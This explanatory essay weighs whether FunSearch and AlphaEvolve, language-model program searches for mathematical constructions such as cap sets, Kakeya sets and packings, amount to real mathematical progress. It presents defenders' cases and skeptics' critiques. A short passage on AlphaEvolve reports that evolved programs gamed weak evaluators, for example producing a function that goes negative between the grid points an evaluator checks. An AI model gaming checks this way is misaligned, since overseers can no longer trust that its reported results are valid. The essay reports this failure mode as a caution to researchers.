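# Do FunSearch and AlphaEvolve-style searches for constructions count as real mathematical progress?

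## How the searches work and what earlier machine searches had done

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve are computer systems from Google DeepMind that search for mathematical objects such as large point sets, dense packings and functions with extreme properties. They do this by having a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) write and rewrite programs. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, and *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) introduced its more powerful successor. On a number of open problems, the two systems have found better objects than anybody had before. Mathematicians disagree about the value of these results. Some who have used the systems count the results as real, if mostly modest, contributions, while skeptics see incremental numerical optimization that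 yields little insight. Much of the disagreement depends on what such an object proves and how the search arrived at it.

### What a construction proves

A construction is an explicit mathematical object whose existence proves a bound. FunSearch became known for its work on the cap set problem, whose smallest cases can be solved by hand. The problem concerns vectors of length n whose entries are 0, 1 or 2, added entry by entry modulo 3, so that 1 + 2 = 0. A cap set is a set of these vectors in which no three distinct members sum to zero. Three distinct vectors sum to zero exactly when, in every position, their entries are all the same or all different. Geometrically, this means the three lie on a line. The problem is to find how large a cap set can be.

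For n = 2, the set {00, 01, 10, 11} is a cap set, so the maximum is at least 4. Anyone can check this in a minute, regardless of who or what found the set. Proving that the maximum is exactly 4 takes a different kind of argument, because it has to rule out all 126 sets of five vectors. Suppose five vectors contained no full line. The nine possible vectors split into three parallel lines, each holding at most two of the five, so one line, L, holds exactly one of them, p. The three other lines through p cover everything off L, including the remaining four vectors, so one of those lines contains two of the four. Those two and p form a full line, which contradicts the assumption.

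A construction bounds the unknown quantity from one side only, and bounding it from the other side requires a proof about all possible objects. A construction gives a lower bound when a problem asks for the largest object and an upper bound when it asks for the smallest. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025), a study of AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, notes that for this reason only one of the two bounds was within the tool's reach in many cases. The gap between the bounds can be wide. The size of the largest cap set in n dimensions grows roughly like C^n for some constant C. Constructions have shown that C is at least about 2.22, while Jordan Ellenberg and Dion Gijswijt proved in 2017 that it is at most 2.756.

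People who argue about whether these searches make progress often mean different things by the word. Some mean a better record, which is a construction that beats the best one known at the time. Others mean a settled question. A construction can settle a question by matching a proven limit on how good any construction can be, or by being a counterexample to a conjecture about all objects of some kind. A new record that does neither narrows the gap but leaves the question open. Progress can also mean better human understanding, which a construction may or may not bring.

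In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), the topologist William Thurston made the classic case for judging mathematical progress by the understanding it brings. He thought it was better to start by asking how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics than how they prove theorems. His example was the four-color theorem, which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved with a massive computer calculation. Thurston thought the controversy that followed had little to do with doubts about the proof and reflected people's desire to understand why the theorem was true. He also mentioned newcomers to computing who print out the first 10,000 primes and then find that the printout isn't what they wanted. A record cap set given as a list of vectors may likewise fail to provide the understanding mathematicians want.

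According to *Mathematical Illustration* (2026), Thurston was defending his own work against Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had held up his geometrization theorem as a grand insight without a fully published proof. He was not writing about machine search, but his essay sets a demanding standard, by which settling a question can still leave the main job undone.

### Inside FunSearch

In eight dimensions there are 3^8 = 6,561 vectors and 2^6,561 sets of them, a number with almost 2,000 digits. FunSearch uses program search, meaning it looks through programs that build sets rather than through the sets themselves.

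The user supplies three pieces of code. A greedy program goes through the vectors in order of priority and adds each one to a set unless it would complete a forbidden triple with two vectors already there. A priority function, the only part that the language model rewrites, determines the order by giving every vector a number. An evaluator runs each candidate and scores the result, in this case by the size of the finished set.

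FunSearch keeps a population of priority functions with their scores, split into ten "islands" that evolve separately. It picks an island at random and draws two functions from it, favoring high scores and, between functions with equal scores, shorter code. It pastes both into a prompt, the worse as version 0 and the better as version 1, followed by the first line of a version 2, which the language model completes. The evaluator runs the new function, discards it if it crashes or exceeds its time limit, and otherwise adds it to the same island. Every four hours, the system clears the worse half of the islands and restarts each from the best function on a surviving island. Romera-Paredes and colleagues drew on the order of a million samples from a fast model, without training it further on their problems.

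In this arrangement the language model cannot produce an invalid cap set, because the greedy program rejects every vector that would break the rule. A poor priority function can at worst produce a small set. Ellenberg, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who rebuilt FunSearch for working mathematicians in *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* (2025), think the method works best on such "hard-soft" problems, where rigorous code supervises an imprecise heuristic.

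The rule "fewest 2s first" shows what a priority function does. The greedy program starts with the vectors that contain no 2 and accepts all of them, because any three distinct 0/1 vectors differ in some position, and with only two values available they can't be all different there. The program can't add any vector that contains a 2. Replacing each 2 with 0 gives one vector already in the set, replacing each 2 with 1 gives another, and these two form a forbidden triple with the original. The resulting set has 2^n vectors, which is 4 for n = 2, the optimum; 8 for n = 3, where the optimum is 9; and 256 for n = 8, where the record before FunSearch was 496. The priority function that FunSearch starts from produces the same 2^n vectors, because it returns zero for everything and the program breaks ties in dictionary order.

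For n = 3, a better rule is not hard to write down. It gives top priority to the vectors whose third entry equals the sum of the squares of the first two, modulo 3. There are nine of these, no three of them sum to zero, and the greedy program takes them all. The million samples are for finding such a rule in eight dimensions. The search can produce similar rules. For example, the supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* prints one for nine dimensions that ranks vectors largely by sums of squares, modulo 3, over blocks of their entries.

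FunSearch gives the language model very little information about the problem. The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2024), in *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*, a skeptical review of FunSearch, wrote that nobody tells the model what problem it is working on. That is nearly right. The prompt omits the greedy program, the evaluator and the rule about triples, but the comment at the head of the cap set priority function mentions "the cap set". Romera-Paredes and colleagues believe the model makes little use of context and mainly supplies varied, working code with an occasional good idea. Davis concluded that an AI with superhuman mathematical ability would have no chance to use that ability in the same role.

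Searching through programs can work better than searching through objects, even though calling a language model takes far more computation than moving a vector. Georgiev and colleagues argue that this is because mathematically nice objects tend to have short descriptions as code, while the mediocre objects on which an ordinary search gets stuck mostly don't. The FunSearch team made the same point in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. Davis called this a red herring, since about 40 lines of code can in principle find the true maximum for any n by brute force, though they would never finish running. He is right that shortness alone can't be the explanation. FunSearch favors short code that also runs within a time limit, and there is some evidence that this leads it toward structured solutions. In one experiment, on a building block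 for high-dimensional cap sets, all three successful runs arrived at a highly symmetric solution, although fewer than 1% of the solutions have that symmetry.

### What AlphaEvolve changed

FunSearch evolves one function of perhaps 10 to 20 lines of Python, while AlphaEvolve evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines in any programming language. In AlphaEvolve, the user marks the blocks that may change, and the model usually edits the existing code instead of writing a new function. A FunSearch evaluation has to finish within about 20 minutes on one processor, but an AlphaEvolve evaluation can run for hours on many machines at once. AlphaEvolve also needs only thousands of model calls, where FunSearch needed millions.

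The biggest change from FunSearch to AlphaEvolve is in the prompts, which can now include a plain-language problem statement, equations, relevant papers, and earlier programs with their scores and output. Davis's complaint about the wasted slot therefore applies much less to AlphaEvolve. FunSearch gained nothing from larger models, but Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve works better as the underlying model improves.

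Georgiev and colleagues describe two ways of using AlphaEvolve. In search mode, the evolved program searches for a construction of a fixed size instead of writing one down directly. It has a time limit of, say, 100 seconds, and its score is the score of the best construction it finds. This helps make up for the slowness of the language model, since a single call to it starts a fast computation that tries millions of candidates. Each new program can also start from the best construction so far and try to improve it, so early programs make large, rough gains and later ones make small refinements. The final construction is the product of a series of specialized heuristics that are hard to read.

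In generalizer mode, a single program must produce a good object for every size n, and the evaluator scores it over a range of sizes. The team hopes the program will find a pattern in the small cases that continues for larger n. Surprisingly, this worked better when the team showed the system less, only its best solutions for small n. A good score over many sizes is evidence for a general formula, which someone must then prove.

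The choice of mode matters for the argument about progress. Search mode is designed only to improve a number, though people can still study the object it finds. Generalizer mode is meant to produce a statement about infinitely many cases, which is much closer to what mathematicians ordinarily call a theorem. It is also harder, and Georgiev and colleagues used search mode by default when they only wanted good constructions.

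AlphaEvolve's freedom means that no fixed greedy program guarantees valid output, so validity depends entirely on the evaluator. The same team saw evolved programs exploit gaps in the evaluator. For instance, if a function has to be positive everywhere and the evaluator only checks a grid of points, the search may well find a function that dips below zero between those points.

### Earlier machine searches

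Computers had been finding constructions for decades before FunSearch. They found many of the best known packings of circles in a square and many of the record error-correcting codes, which are lists of words different enough from each other to survive transmission errors. In 1989 Geoffrey Exoo used simulated annealing, a kind of randomized trial and error, to color the connections among 42 points in two colors so that no five points had all their connections in one color. This proved that the Ramsey number R(5,5), the smallest number of points for which no such coloring exists, is at least 43. Ellenberg and colleagues recount that the Polymath8 collaboration on gaps between primes built its tables of narrow prime patterns partly with genetic algorithms. These are constructions in the same sense as FunSearch's, and they too give bounds in only one direction.

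In the earlier machine searches, a person designed the search around the problem. For example, the cap set bound that FunSearch beat came from a SAT solver, a general program for satisfying logical constraints. Fred Tyrrell, who obtained the bound, had narrowed the search by hand with extra constraints, which he said came from small examples, "heuristic arguments and a healthy dose of educated guesswork".

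Graffiti, which Siemion Fajtlowicz developed in the 1980s, generated conjectures, mostly inequalities between properties of graphs, for mathematicians to prove or refute. It was more a precursor to searches for constructions than an alternative to them. In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, Davies and colleagues (2021) judged that earlier conjecture-generating systems had either produced useful conjectures with methods that did not carry over easily to other areas, or used general methods that had not yet produced valuable results.

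Researchers then began using machine learning to search for the objects themselves. In 2021 Adam Zsolt Wagner, later a developer of AlphaEvolve, used reinforcement learning (trial, error and reward) to train a neural network to write out graphs one edge at a time, and refuted several published conjectures with the results. Such counterexamples settle the question, unlike most numerical improvements. DeepMind's AlphaTensor (2022) used reinforcement learning to find faster ways of multiplying matrices. Romera-Paredes, who worked on both AlphaTensor and FunSearch, told a reporter that AlphaTensor was great at matrix multiplication "but basically nothing else" (quoted by Davis). PatternBoost (2024), which disproved a 30-year-old conjecture, alternates between ordinary local search and a neural network that learns to imitate the best objects found so far.

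Program search does not always beat these methods. On the problem of choosing points from a 64-by-64 grid so that no three form an isosceles triangle, PatternBoost reached 110 points, while the version of FunSearch rebuilt by Ellenberg and colleagues reached 96. PatternBoost had an advantage, however, because it started from sets of 108 points that other methods had found.

Program search mostly added breadth. By changing the evaluator and the starting code, a user can apply the same system to cap sets, packings or inequalities. The language model also replaces the hand-made list of allowed mutations that older genetic programming needed for every new problem. Georgiev and colleagues say that setting up a problem for AlphaEvolve usually took up to a few hours, and expect that an equivalent traditional set-up would typically take significantly longer. However, *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*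 (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, describes experts putting in significant effort over many months to find the hidden constraints and the scoring that would lead it to valid solutions. Both accounts can be true, since a first evaluator may take a few hours and the right one much longer. Georgiev's team also found that experts in a problem always got much better results from the system than non-experts.

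The other addition is readable output, though how readable it is varies. One of FunSearch's cap set ingredients is a collection of more than 200,000 vectors, generated by a program a few lines long. A mathematician can study that program in a way that nobody can study the list of vectors, or the weights of a neural network like AlphaTensor's. Search mode loses most of this readability and leaves the mathematician with the object itself, much as Exoo's annealing did in 1989.

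## The case that the constructions are real progress

Most defenders of these constructions have worked with the systems themselves, and they argue from specific cases. The oldest case is the cap set problem. In the FunSearch paper, Alhussein Fawzi of Google DeepMind, Jordan Ellenberg, who had helped to prove the upper bound on cap sets, and their coauthors argued that language models could now make discoveries on established open problems. Their main evidence was a pair of results about cap sets.

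### Cap sets

In eight dimensions FunSearch found a cap set of 512 vectors, 16 more than the previous record. It also raised the lower bound on the growth constant C from 2.2180 to 2.2202. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) traces the two kinds of bound to separate finite objects, so the second result is not a consequence of the first.

Repeating a cap set, by writing its vectors end to end in every combination, produces cap sets in higher dimensions. A set of size c^n in n dimensions therefore proves that the growth rate C is at least c. The 512-vector set in eight dimensions gives 512^(1/8), about 2.181, which is worse than the 2.195 already known from a 112-vector set in six dimensions. Hametner and Tyrrell (2026) proved in *Beating Product Constructions for Linear Equations Over Finite Fields* that repetition never gives the best growth rate, whatever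 the starting set.

Their proof is also a small example of what FunSearch was looking for. From a cap set A they make two new cap sets, A1 and A2, in twice the dimension, each with |A|² members. Neither contains the zero vector, and a member of A1 and a member of A2 never sum to zero. They then build long vectors from r blocks, with one block of zeros, blocks from A1 before it and blocks from A2 after it. If three such vectors have their zero blocks in different places, then where the middle zero block falls, one of the other two vectors has a member of A1 and the other has a member of A2, so the three can't sum to zero. If only two of the zero blocks coincide, nothing cancels the third vector's block in that position. The zero block can go in r places, so the set has r·|A|^(2r−2) members, which is more than the |A|^(2r) from plain repetition once r exceeds |A|².

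Hametner and Tyrrell calculate that this pattern would improve the record only in the 452nd decimal place. But there are much better lists of patterns, called admissible sets, and FunSearch searched for those. Each pattern specifies which of three ingredient sets to draw from for each block.

FunSearch's first success, with patterns of 12 blocks, moved the bound only from 2.2180 to 2.2184. Ellenberg then saw a symmetry in the program that nobody had noticed. The 12 positions fall into four groups of three, and rotating the positions within a group leaves the list of patterns unchanged. The team next searched only among symmetric lists, which made the search much smaller because adding a pattern also adds its rotations. This produced a list of 3,003 patterns of 15 blocks, which gave 2.2194, and one of 237,984 patterns of 24 blocks, which gave 2.2202. More than four-fifths of the total gain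 therefore came after a person had learned something from reading the program.

*X-evolve* (2025), which introduced a rival search system, describes FunSearch's improvement of the lower bound to 2.2202 as the largest in 20 years, though it closed only about 0.4% of the gap to the upper bound of about 2.755. In *New Lower Bounds for Cap Sets* (2022), Fred Tyrrell had written that he did not expect a significant increase from computer searches for more admissible sets alone. With his six-dimensional building blocks, even the best admissible sets imaginable would raise the lower bound only to about 2.233. FunSearch achieved about a seventh of that possible increase, so whether Tyrrell was wrong depends on what counts as significant.

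Others have improved the bound since. *X-evolve* reached 2.2203 with a list of 1,270,863 patterns, a sign that longer lists were yielding smaller and smaller gains. In September 2026, Eric Naslund announced 2.22175, and in November, Lu (2026) proved in *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets* that C is greater than 2.2292. Lu's proof uses FunSearch's 512-vector set. Deleting one coordinate from every vector makes some of them coincide in pairs, at 160 points in seven dimensions, and Lu builds the ingredients of the construction around these points. Unlike in all the earlier constructions, the ingredients don't have to be cap sets themselves.

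So the 512-vector set is now part of the best bound on the growth rate, even though it contributes nothing to that rate by repetition. This is good evidence that a record construction can be raw material for later mathematics. But the increase in the bound from 2.2203 to 2.2292 is about four times as large as FunSearch's whole gain, and it came from a new way of combining objects, with the help of a family of sets that Paul Erdős and four coauthors published in 1997.

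### Sixty-seven problems

The argument for AlphaEvolve depends less on any single record. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that in a study of 67 problems by Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner, AlphaEvolve improved slightly on the best known solution for 23, matched it for 36 and fell short on 8. The team took up a new problem every day or two for a few months. Gómez-Serrano told the magazine that an expert in the right area might have obtained any one of the results in a few months, while his team got comparable results "in the span of a day or two" without being experts in many of the fields.

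This argument rests on the time that the searches save. A typical improvement may be no deeper than what a specialist with good optimization software could have found, and Georgiev and colleagues say so about some of theirs. But specialists have limited time, and many problems had never received a few months of their work. Tao, in a blog post of 5 November 2025, adds that the advantage grows with variants of a problem, because much of the prompt and the evaluator can be reused. After AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solution to the "moving sofa" problem of finding the largest shape that can turn a corner in a corridor, the team gave it a three-dimensional version and got new designs.

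The comparison is slightly too favorable to the machine. The expert who needs a few months is hypothetical, and the non-experts who needed a day or two were Tao (one of the most accomplished problem-solvers alive), another professional analyst, and two Google DeepMind mathematicians who knew the system well. Someone with less mathematical judgment might not do as well in that time.

Tao also values the readability of many solutions. One test was to find the function that comes closest to breaking the Gagliardo–Nirenberg inequality, which limits the size of a function in terms of its rate of change. Standard software would return a table of values, but AlphaEvolve wrote a program that sampled from the exact formula for the best function, and a person could read that formula off from the code. The formula was already in the literature, though, and Tao notes that on well-known problems the language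 model often came up with the right answer almost at once. In other cases there was little to read because the code just called a standard optimization routine.

Tao also sees value in systematically recording the searches that fail. The team ran AlphaEvolve against several famous conjectures, including Sendov's conjecture on the roots of polynomials and Sidorenko's on patterns in graphs, and found no counterexamples. AlphaEvolve usually found only the examples that people already believed to be extreme. Mathematicians have presumably run many such searches in private, but they rarely publish the failures, so others hear of them by word of mouth at best. Tao can imagine it becoming common to run a search like this before proposing a conjecture. Georgiev and colleagues suggest labeling some inequalities "AlphaEvolve-hard" to tell researchers that the obvious ideas have already failed.

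A failed search proves nothing about the conjecture, as Tao says. Its usefulness depends on whether the search was good enough for failure to be informative, and whether people report every attempt. The 67-problem study reported all of its attempts, even the brief ones. More broadly, Tao told Quanta Magazine, AI models in mathematics have had "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures".

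### Kakeya and Nikodym sets

Some of the best cases in the study come from generalizer mode. A simple one is the search for small Kakeya sets. Among points with three coordinates, all calculated modulo a prime p, a Kakeya set is a set that contains a complete line in every direction. For p = 5 there are 125 points and 31 directions. Since 31 separate lines would need 155 points, the lines have to share points.

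For primes p that are one more than a multiple of 4, AlphaEvolve's set consists mostly of the points (x, y, z) for which y + z + x² + g and y − z + x² + g are both squares modulo p, where g is (p − 1)/4 and 0 counts as a square. Along any line in the direction (1, b, c), both expressions are quadratics in x that begin with x². Shifting the line sideways changes their constant terms, and some shift makes the two quadratics exactly (x + (b + c)/2)² and (x + (b − c)/2)². Both are then squares at every point, so the set contains the whole line. The remaining directions lie in the plane x = 0, and a few extra points in that plane complete a line in each of them.

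For p = 5 the squares are 0, 1 and 4. This gives 3 × 3 = 9 points for each value of x, and extra points bring the plane x = 0 up to 17. The total is 4 × 9 + 17 = 53 of the 125 points. In general the size is at most p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8. AlphaEvolve found the construction by testing programs on many primes. Deep Think, a reasoning system built on Google's Gemini models, then derived the formula and proved it, and AlphaProof, another Google DeepMind system, put the proof into a form that the proof checker Lean could verify.

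The improvement is very small. Boris Bukh and Ting-Wei Chao already had a construction with the same first two terms, p³/4 + 7p²/8, and an error of order p. AlphaEvolve's set improves only the error term. For p = 101 the set has 266,501 points, and a difference of order p is roughly a hundred points. Georgiev and colleagues instead found it striking that the three systems could together get from an observed pattern to a formally verified theorem. The result is a theorem about infinitely many primes with a proof anyone can check, which is more than most numerical records provide.

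In four dimensions, the team thought at first that AlphaEvolve had found a larger improvement, but then discovered that Bukh and Chao had already published essentially the same construction. Apart from trivial changes of variable, the two agree exactly outside a three-dimensional subspace. Nobody had given AlphaEvolve that paper, but Tao could not tell whether the model had learned the construction in training or reached it some other way. Deep Think's proof still added a more precise size for the set and a connection with elliptic curves, which explains why the error grows like p^(3/2). AlphaProof could not handle that proof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand.

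Nikodym sets are a better example of a machine's construction leading to human mathematics. In a Nikodym set N, every point of the space lies on a line whose other points all belong to N. Mathematicians expect such a set to contain nearly the whole space, so the problem is how many points it can leave out. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found new constructions that leave out algebraic surfaces. The team analyzed them with Deep Think's help and found that they leave out fewer points than random removal does, which Tao admits was an obvious thing to try. The comparison led him to a hybrid that removes random surfaces of low degree and then repairs the result, and it beats both the algebraic and the random constructions. Proofs produced entirely by humans show that this method leaves out about 2.44·p²·log p points in three dimensions for large p and improves the record in every higher dimension.

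AlphaEvolve contributed nothing here by the standard of records, because its construction did worse than a random one. It did contribute something real by Thurston's standard, since Tao looked at the construction, understood why it fell short and thought of a better hybrid. It is hard to say how much credit AlphaEvolve deserves, because Tao might have reached the hybrid from the random construction alone.

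In a related experiment on Nikodym sets in the plane, a one-sentence human hint led AlphaEvolve to much better constructions. When q, the number of elements in the underlying number system, is a perfect square, mathematicians know how to leave out about q^(3/2) points. Without hints, AlphaEvolve left out only about q·log q. Georgiev and colleagues then told it that a set of the better size existed, but not how to build one. It immediately found constructions of the right order, and eventually several that matched the known bound.

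The arithmetic Kakeya problem led to a second paper by Tao, this time from search mode. The problem concerns two random whole numbers, X and Y, and uses entropy, which measures how much information a random quantity carries. It asks how large the entropy of one combination of X and Y, such as their difference, can be when the entropies of X, Y and certain other combinations are limited. AlphaEvolve first produced discrete versions of the bell curve, which were not optimal but slightly improved the published bounds. Inspired by this, Tao proved how the bounds behave when the number of combinations stays fixed and their coefficients become more complicated. The program itself mattered little here, because the object it produced had a recognizable shape that a mathematician could work with.

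### Finite objects that prove general theorems

A construction normally gives a bound from one side only, but in some fields existing theory turns a single finite object into a statement about all objects of some kind. Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan (2025), in *AI as a research partner*, used AlphaEvolve this way to study the limits of algorithms. Their problems include a version of the traveling salesman problem and MAX-k-CUT, which asks how to divide the nodes of a network into k groups so that as many links as possible run between different groups. For such problems, theorists try to prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always come within a certain factor of the best answer.

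A common way to prove a limit on what efficient algorithms can do is to start from a problem already proved hard and translate it into the new one, replacing each of its pieces with a copy of a small fixed structure called a gadget. If the gadget has the right properties, the new problem is hard too. The gadget is finite, so a computer can score it, which makes it a suitable target for AlphaEvolve. The resulting theorem applies to all efficient algorithms. That generality comes mostly from the older theorem, but a better gadget gives a stronger limit.

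These limits for MAX-k-CUT may not be the best for long. *OpenAI Math* (2026), a catalogue of manuscripts by an unreleased OpenAI model, includes one on the Unique Games Conjecture and optimal approximation thresholds. A proof of that conjecture would determine the exact approximation threshold for MAX-k-CUT.

The strongest example of a search that brought understanding is from 2026 and began with a question about permutations. In the Bruhat order, one permutation of n items lies below another if a series of swaps leads from the first to the second and each swap makes the arrangement more disordered. The permutations between two given ones form an interval. Some intervals have the structure of a hypercube, a cube in any number of dimensions, but hypercubes quickly become rare among larger intervals. With seven items, 93% of the intervals of length 3 are hypercubes, and none of length 10 or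 more are.

Ellenberg, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes*, originally looked for pairs of permutations with a large "d-invariant", a measure of an interval's complexity that appears in several branches of algebra, rather than for hypercubes. They could reach 2n − 4 for even n by hand and wondered whether that was the limit. FunSearch, for about $10 in model calls, found programs that did nearly as well. AlphaEvolve then ran overnight and found a better program of roughly 50 lines. Ellenberg realized that when n is a power of 2, the program shrinks to about five lines. Within a few days the group understood why it worked and could prove that it works for every power of 2.

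When n = 4, each permutation corresponds to a 4-by-4 grid with one mark in each row and column. If the grid is cut into four 2-by-2 blocks, 16 of the 24 permutations have exactly one mark in every block, and those 16 form a four-dimensional hypercube. For larger powers of 2, the same condition applies to blocks of every shape whose area is n, and the hypercube has dimension (n log₂ n)/2. For n = 1,024, the dimension is 5,120, compared with 1,534 from the earlier general lower bound. No hypercube can have more than twice the new dimension. *A massive hypercube hidden in the Bruhat order found by AI*, an account from a group of mathematics institutes, calls the hypercubes optimal, which is a stronger claim than the theorem proves.

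The result also affects neighboring fields. Specialists once thought that a related invariant of certain geometric spaces could never exceed n − 1. Smaller exceptions had already turned up, but in the new examples the invariant grows like n log n. Geordie Williamson, a coauthor, told Quanta Magazine that the structure had been "sitting there for 50 years in front of our nose".

Ellenberg and colleagues contrast the hypercube result with the usual incremental improvements from these systems, which they say are typically hard to interpret. They still have no satisfying explanation of why FunSearch's 512-vector cap set is so large, and they think it possible that none exists. The Bruhat question had a much smaller literature than the cap set problem, so there was more left to find, and its search space of pairs of permutations is small for such problems. Even so, the new hypercubes grow at a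 faster rate than any previously known, and the proof explains why.

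## The case that they are incremental numerical optimization

Ernest Davis published most of the skeptical case in a January 2024 review, within weeks of FunSearch's announcement. He granted that the results were moderately interesting, as far as he could judge. But he thought the language model got too much credit, since people had chosen the problems and written all the code around the one short function it varied. He found Ellenberg's exchange with FunSearch over the cap set symmetry the most interesting part of the project, and he gave Ellenberg 99.99% of the credit for it.

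Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of AI hype, made the same case more briefly in *Sorry, but FunSearch probably isn't a milestone in scientific discovery*. He called the FunSearch paper clever and its title accurate, but pointed out that mathematicians had to write new code for every problem and doubted that the method was general. His assessment isn't independent of Davis's, since he commented on Davis's review before recommending it.

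Both men also objected to the publicity. Google DeepMind predicted on its blog that FunSearch's successors would address "a variety of society's pressing scientific and engineering challenges", and Davis saw essentially no reason to believe it. This is a fair complaint about the company, but it has no bearing on mathematical results such as the cap set of 512 vectors.

Davis partly changed his mind about the method's generality. FunSearch's announcement covered only four problems, and he had called the technique one of the most niche and least promising in the field. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, Davis (2025) accepted that the number and breadth of AlphaEvolve's successes showed the approach could work on other problems, but he still doubted that the results were significant. The most publicized result concerned the kissing number, the largest number of equal, non-overlapping spheres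 that can touch a central sphere of the same size. In 11 dimensions AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, one more than the record, while the best proven upper limit was 868.

Davis compared this with an earlier paper by Mikhail Ganzhinov that had reached 592 spheres. The 26-page paper studies symmetric arrangements, covers the 11-dimensional case in only a paragraph, and also set records in two other dimensions. Davis, who stressed that he is not a mathematician, said this work looked more interesting and more likely to lead to further progress than a search that added one sphere.

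Davis also complained that failures went unreported. The FunSearch paper did not list the other problems the team had tried. For AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind described the 13 problems on which it had set records and left out more than 37 others "to avoid clutter". Without the failures, readers could not work out a success rate for either system. Georgiev and colleagues answered this complaint in November 2025 by publishing all 67 of their problems, including the failures. They also gave some costs. On one test problem, a few dollars' worth of calls to a cheap model was enough to beat the published bound. Davis had also asked for the human hours and the number of abandoned set-ups behind each result, but the study gives only general estimates of these.

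### Bin packing

One of FunSearch's four original problems was online bin packing. Items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and each must go into a bin of fixed capacity before the size of the next is known. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. FunSearch evolved a function that scores the bins for each new item. The function is a decision rule and does not prove a bound, so its value depends entirely on how well it performs and whether anyone learns from it.

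The FunSearch team compared its rules with two standard ones. First fit puts an item into the earliest bin with room for it, and best fit puts it into the fullest such bin. According to figures that Davis reproduces, best fit used between 3.8% and 6.1% more bins than the optimum, depending on the test set, while FunSearch's rules used between 0.03% and 5.30% more. FunSearch's lead over best fit was small on the set with 120 items per test (5.30% against 5.81%) and much larger on the one with 100,000 items (0.03% against 3.79%).

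First fit and best fit were not entirely fair baselines for FunSearch. They are general-purpose rules that use no information about the items to come, while FunSearch evolved its rules on samples from the same distributions as the test data. Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, found no earlier research on either distribution, which would mean there was no specialist record for FunSearch to beat.

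*Beyond the Hype* (Sim, Renau and Hart, 2025) tested the rules on less familiar data, using 6,064 problems from 12 collections. Best fit came first overall. One FunSearch rule came second, but the one behind the 0.03% result had the highest average excess on every collection. The test was hard for FunSearch because it left out the two collections most like the training data. It shows that the rules work best on data similar to what they were trained on, which is consistent with the original scores but makes them much less useful.

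Herrmann and Pallez then worked out why one of the rules succeeds. Suppose each bin holds 150 and the items range from 20 to 100. An item of size 60 arrives when one bin has 75 left and another has 100. Best fit puts it in the fuller bin, leaving a gap of 15 that no later item can fill. FunSearch's rule puts it in the emptier bin, leaving a usable 40. In general, the rule places an item where it leaves a gap of at most 7 or, if no bin allows that, where it leaves more than 21. With 500 items, it uses about 2% fewer bins than best fit. With fewer than 90 items, best fit does better, because fewer items arrive to fill the space that FunSearch's rule leaves open.

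Herrmann and Pallez turned this into a simpler rule with two adjustable parameters, which performs better and works on a wider range of data. They conclude that the problem was fairly easy and that FunSearch's contribution does not amount to a mathematical discovery. Yet they found their rule by analyzing FunSearch's program, much as Ellenberg found his symmetry. FunSearch's rule for the other distribution was far less helpful. One of its lines subtracts the score of the neighboring bin, and Herrmann and Pallez needed several sets of experiments to find out what that line did.

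### Simpler searches on the same problems

It is harder to argue that AlphaEvolve faced weak competition, since specialists had worked on many of its problems. But a simpler method might have done as well. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tested two basic methods on nine of the problems on which AlphaEvolve had set records, with a budget of $20 per problem for each method. The first used a language model to generate 2,000 separate programs and kept the best result. The second generated programs in batches of 20, adding three randomly chosen working programs from the previous batch to each prompt, whereas an evolutionary search would favor high-scoring ones. The model's training data ended before AlphaEvolve's results came out, so it could not have memorized them.

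The batch method matched AlphaEvolve on two problems and beat it on two more, by less than 0.0001 each time. On the other five, it did not reach the records that AlphaEvolve had broken. For the kissing number, it found an arrangement of only 438 spheres. Gideoni and colleagues note that models asked for such an arrangement often write one from scratch instead of extending a known one.

This result supports the skeptics on about half the problems. The other half is hard to explain because AlphaEvolve's prompts contained more expert knowledge and its budget was probably much larger. Both basic methods also depend on a language model that writes programs, so the study casts much more doubt on the elaborate evolutionary machinery than on the idea of searching for constructions with a language model.

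Gideoni and colleagues found that the way people set up a problem matters more than the search. One of the nine problems concerns a function and its Fourier transform, which describes the function as a mixture of waves. Each has a distance from zero beyond which it is never negative, and the problem is how small the product of these two distances can be. Mathematicians had found a function that gave 0.3523. AlphaEvolve improved this to 0.3521 by adjusting three coefficients, and both basic methods did the same.

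The team then let the function combine eight standard polynomials instead of four, and rescaled them to avoid numerical errors. Every method the team tried now reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's. The skeptics' description fits this case well, because the search was fine-tuning a few numbers and the much larger gain came from a better idea that people had.

### Packings without a language model

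Berthold, Kamp and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems*, used global solvers instead of language models. These are general-purpose programs that take an optimization problem written as equations and inequalities and search for the best solution. A global solver divides the possible solutions into regions, calculates a limit on how good any solution in each region could be, and discards regions that can't beat the best solution found so far. The team usually ran a quick local search from many random starting points first, to give the solver solutions to start from.

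AlphaEvolve's records include packing 11 hexagons of side 1 into a larger hexagon of side 3.9301, down from the previous best of 3.9434. The solvers reduced the side to 3.9249 and later to 3.9245. They also beat AlphaEvolve at packing 12 hexagons, and at packing 32 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii.

Two of the five researchers work for FICO, which sells one of the solvers, and the remaining three belong to the institute that develops the other. They have an interest in finding solvers competitive, but others can check the packings because the team published the coordinates. The team also checked its answers to AlphaEvolve's problems with AlphaEvolve's own validation code.

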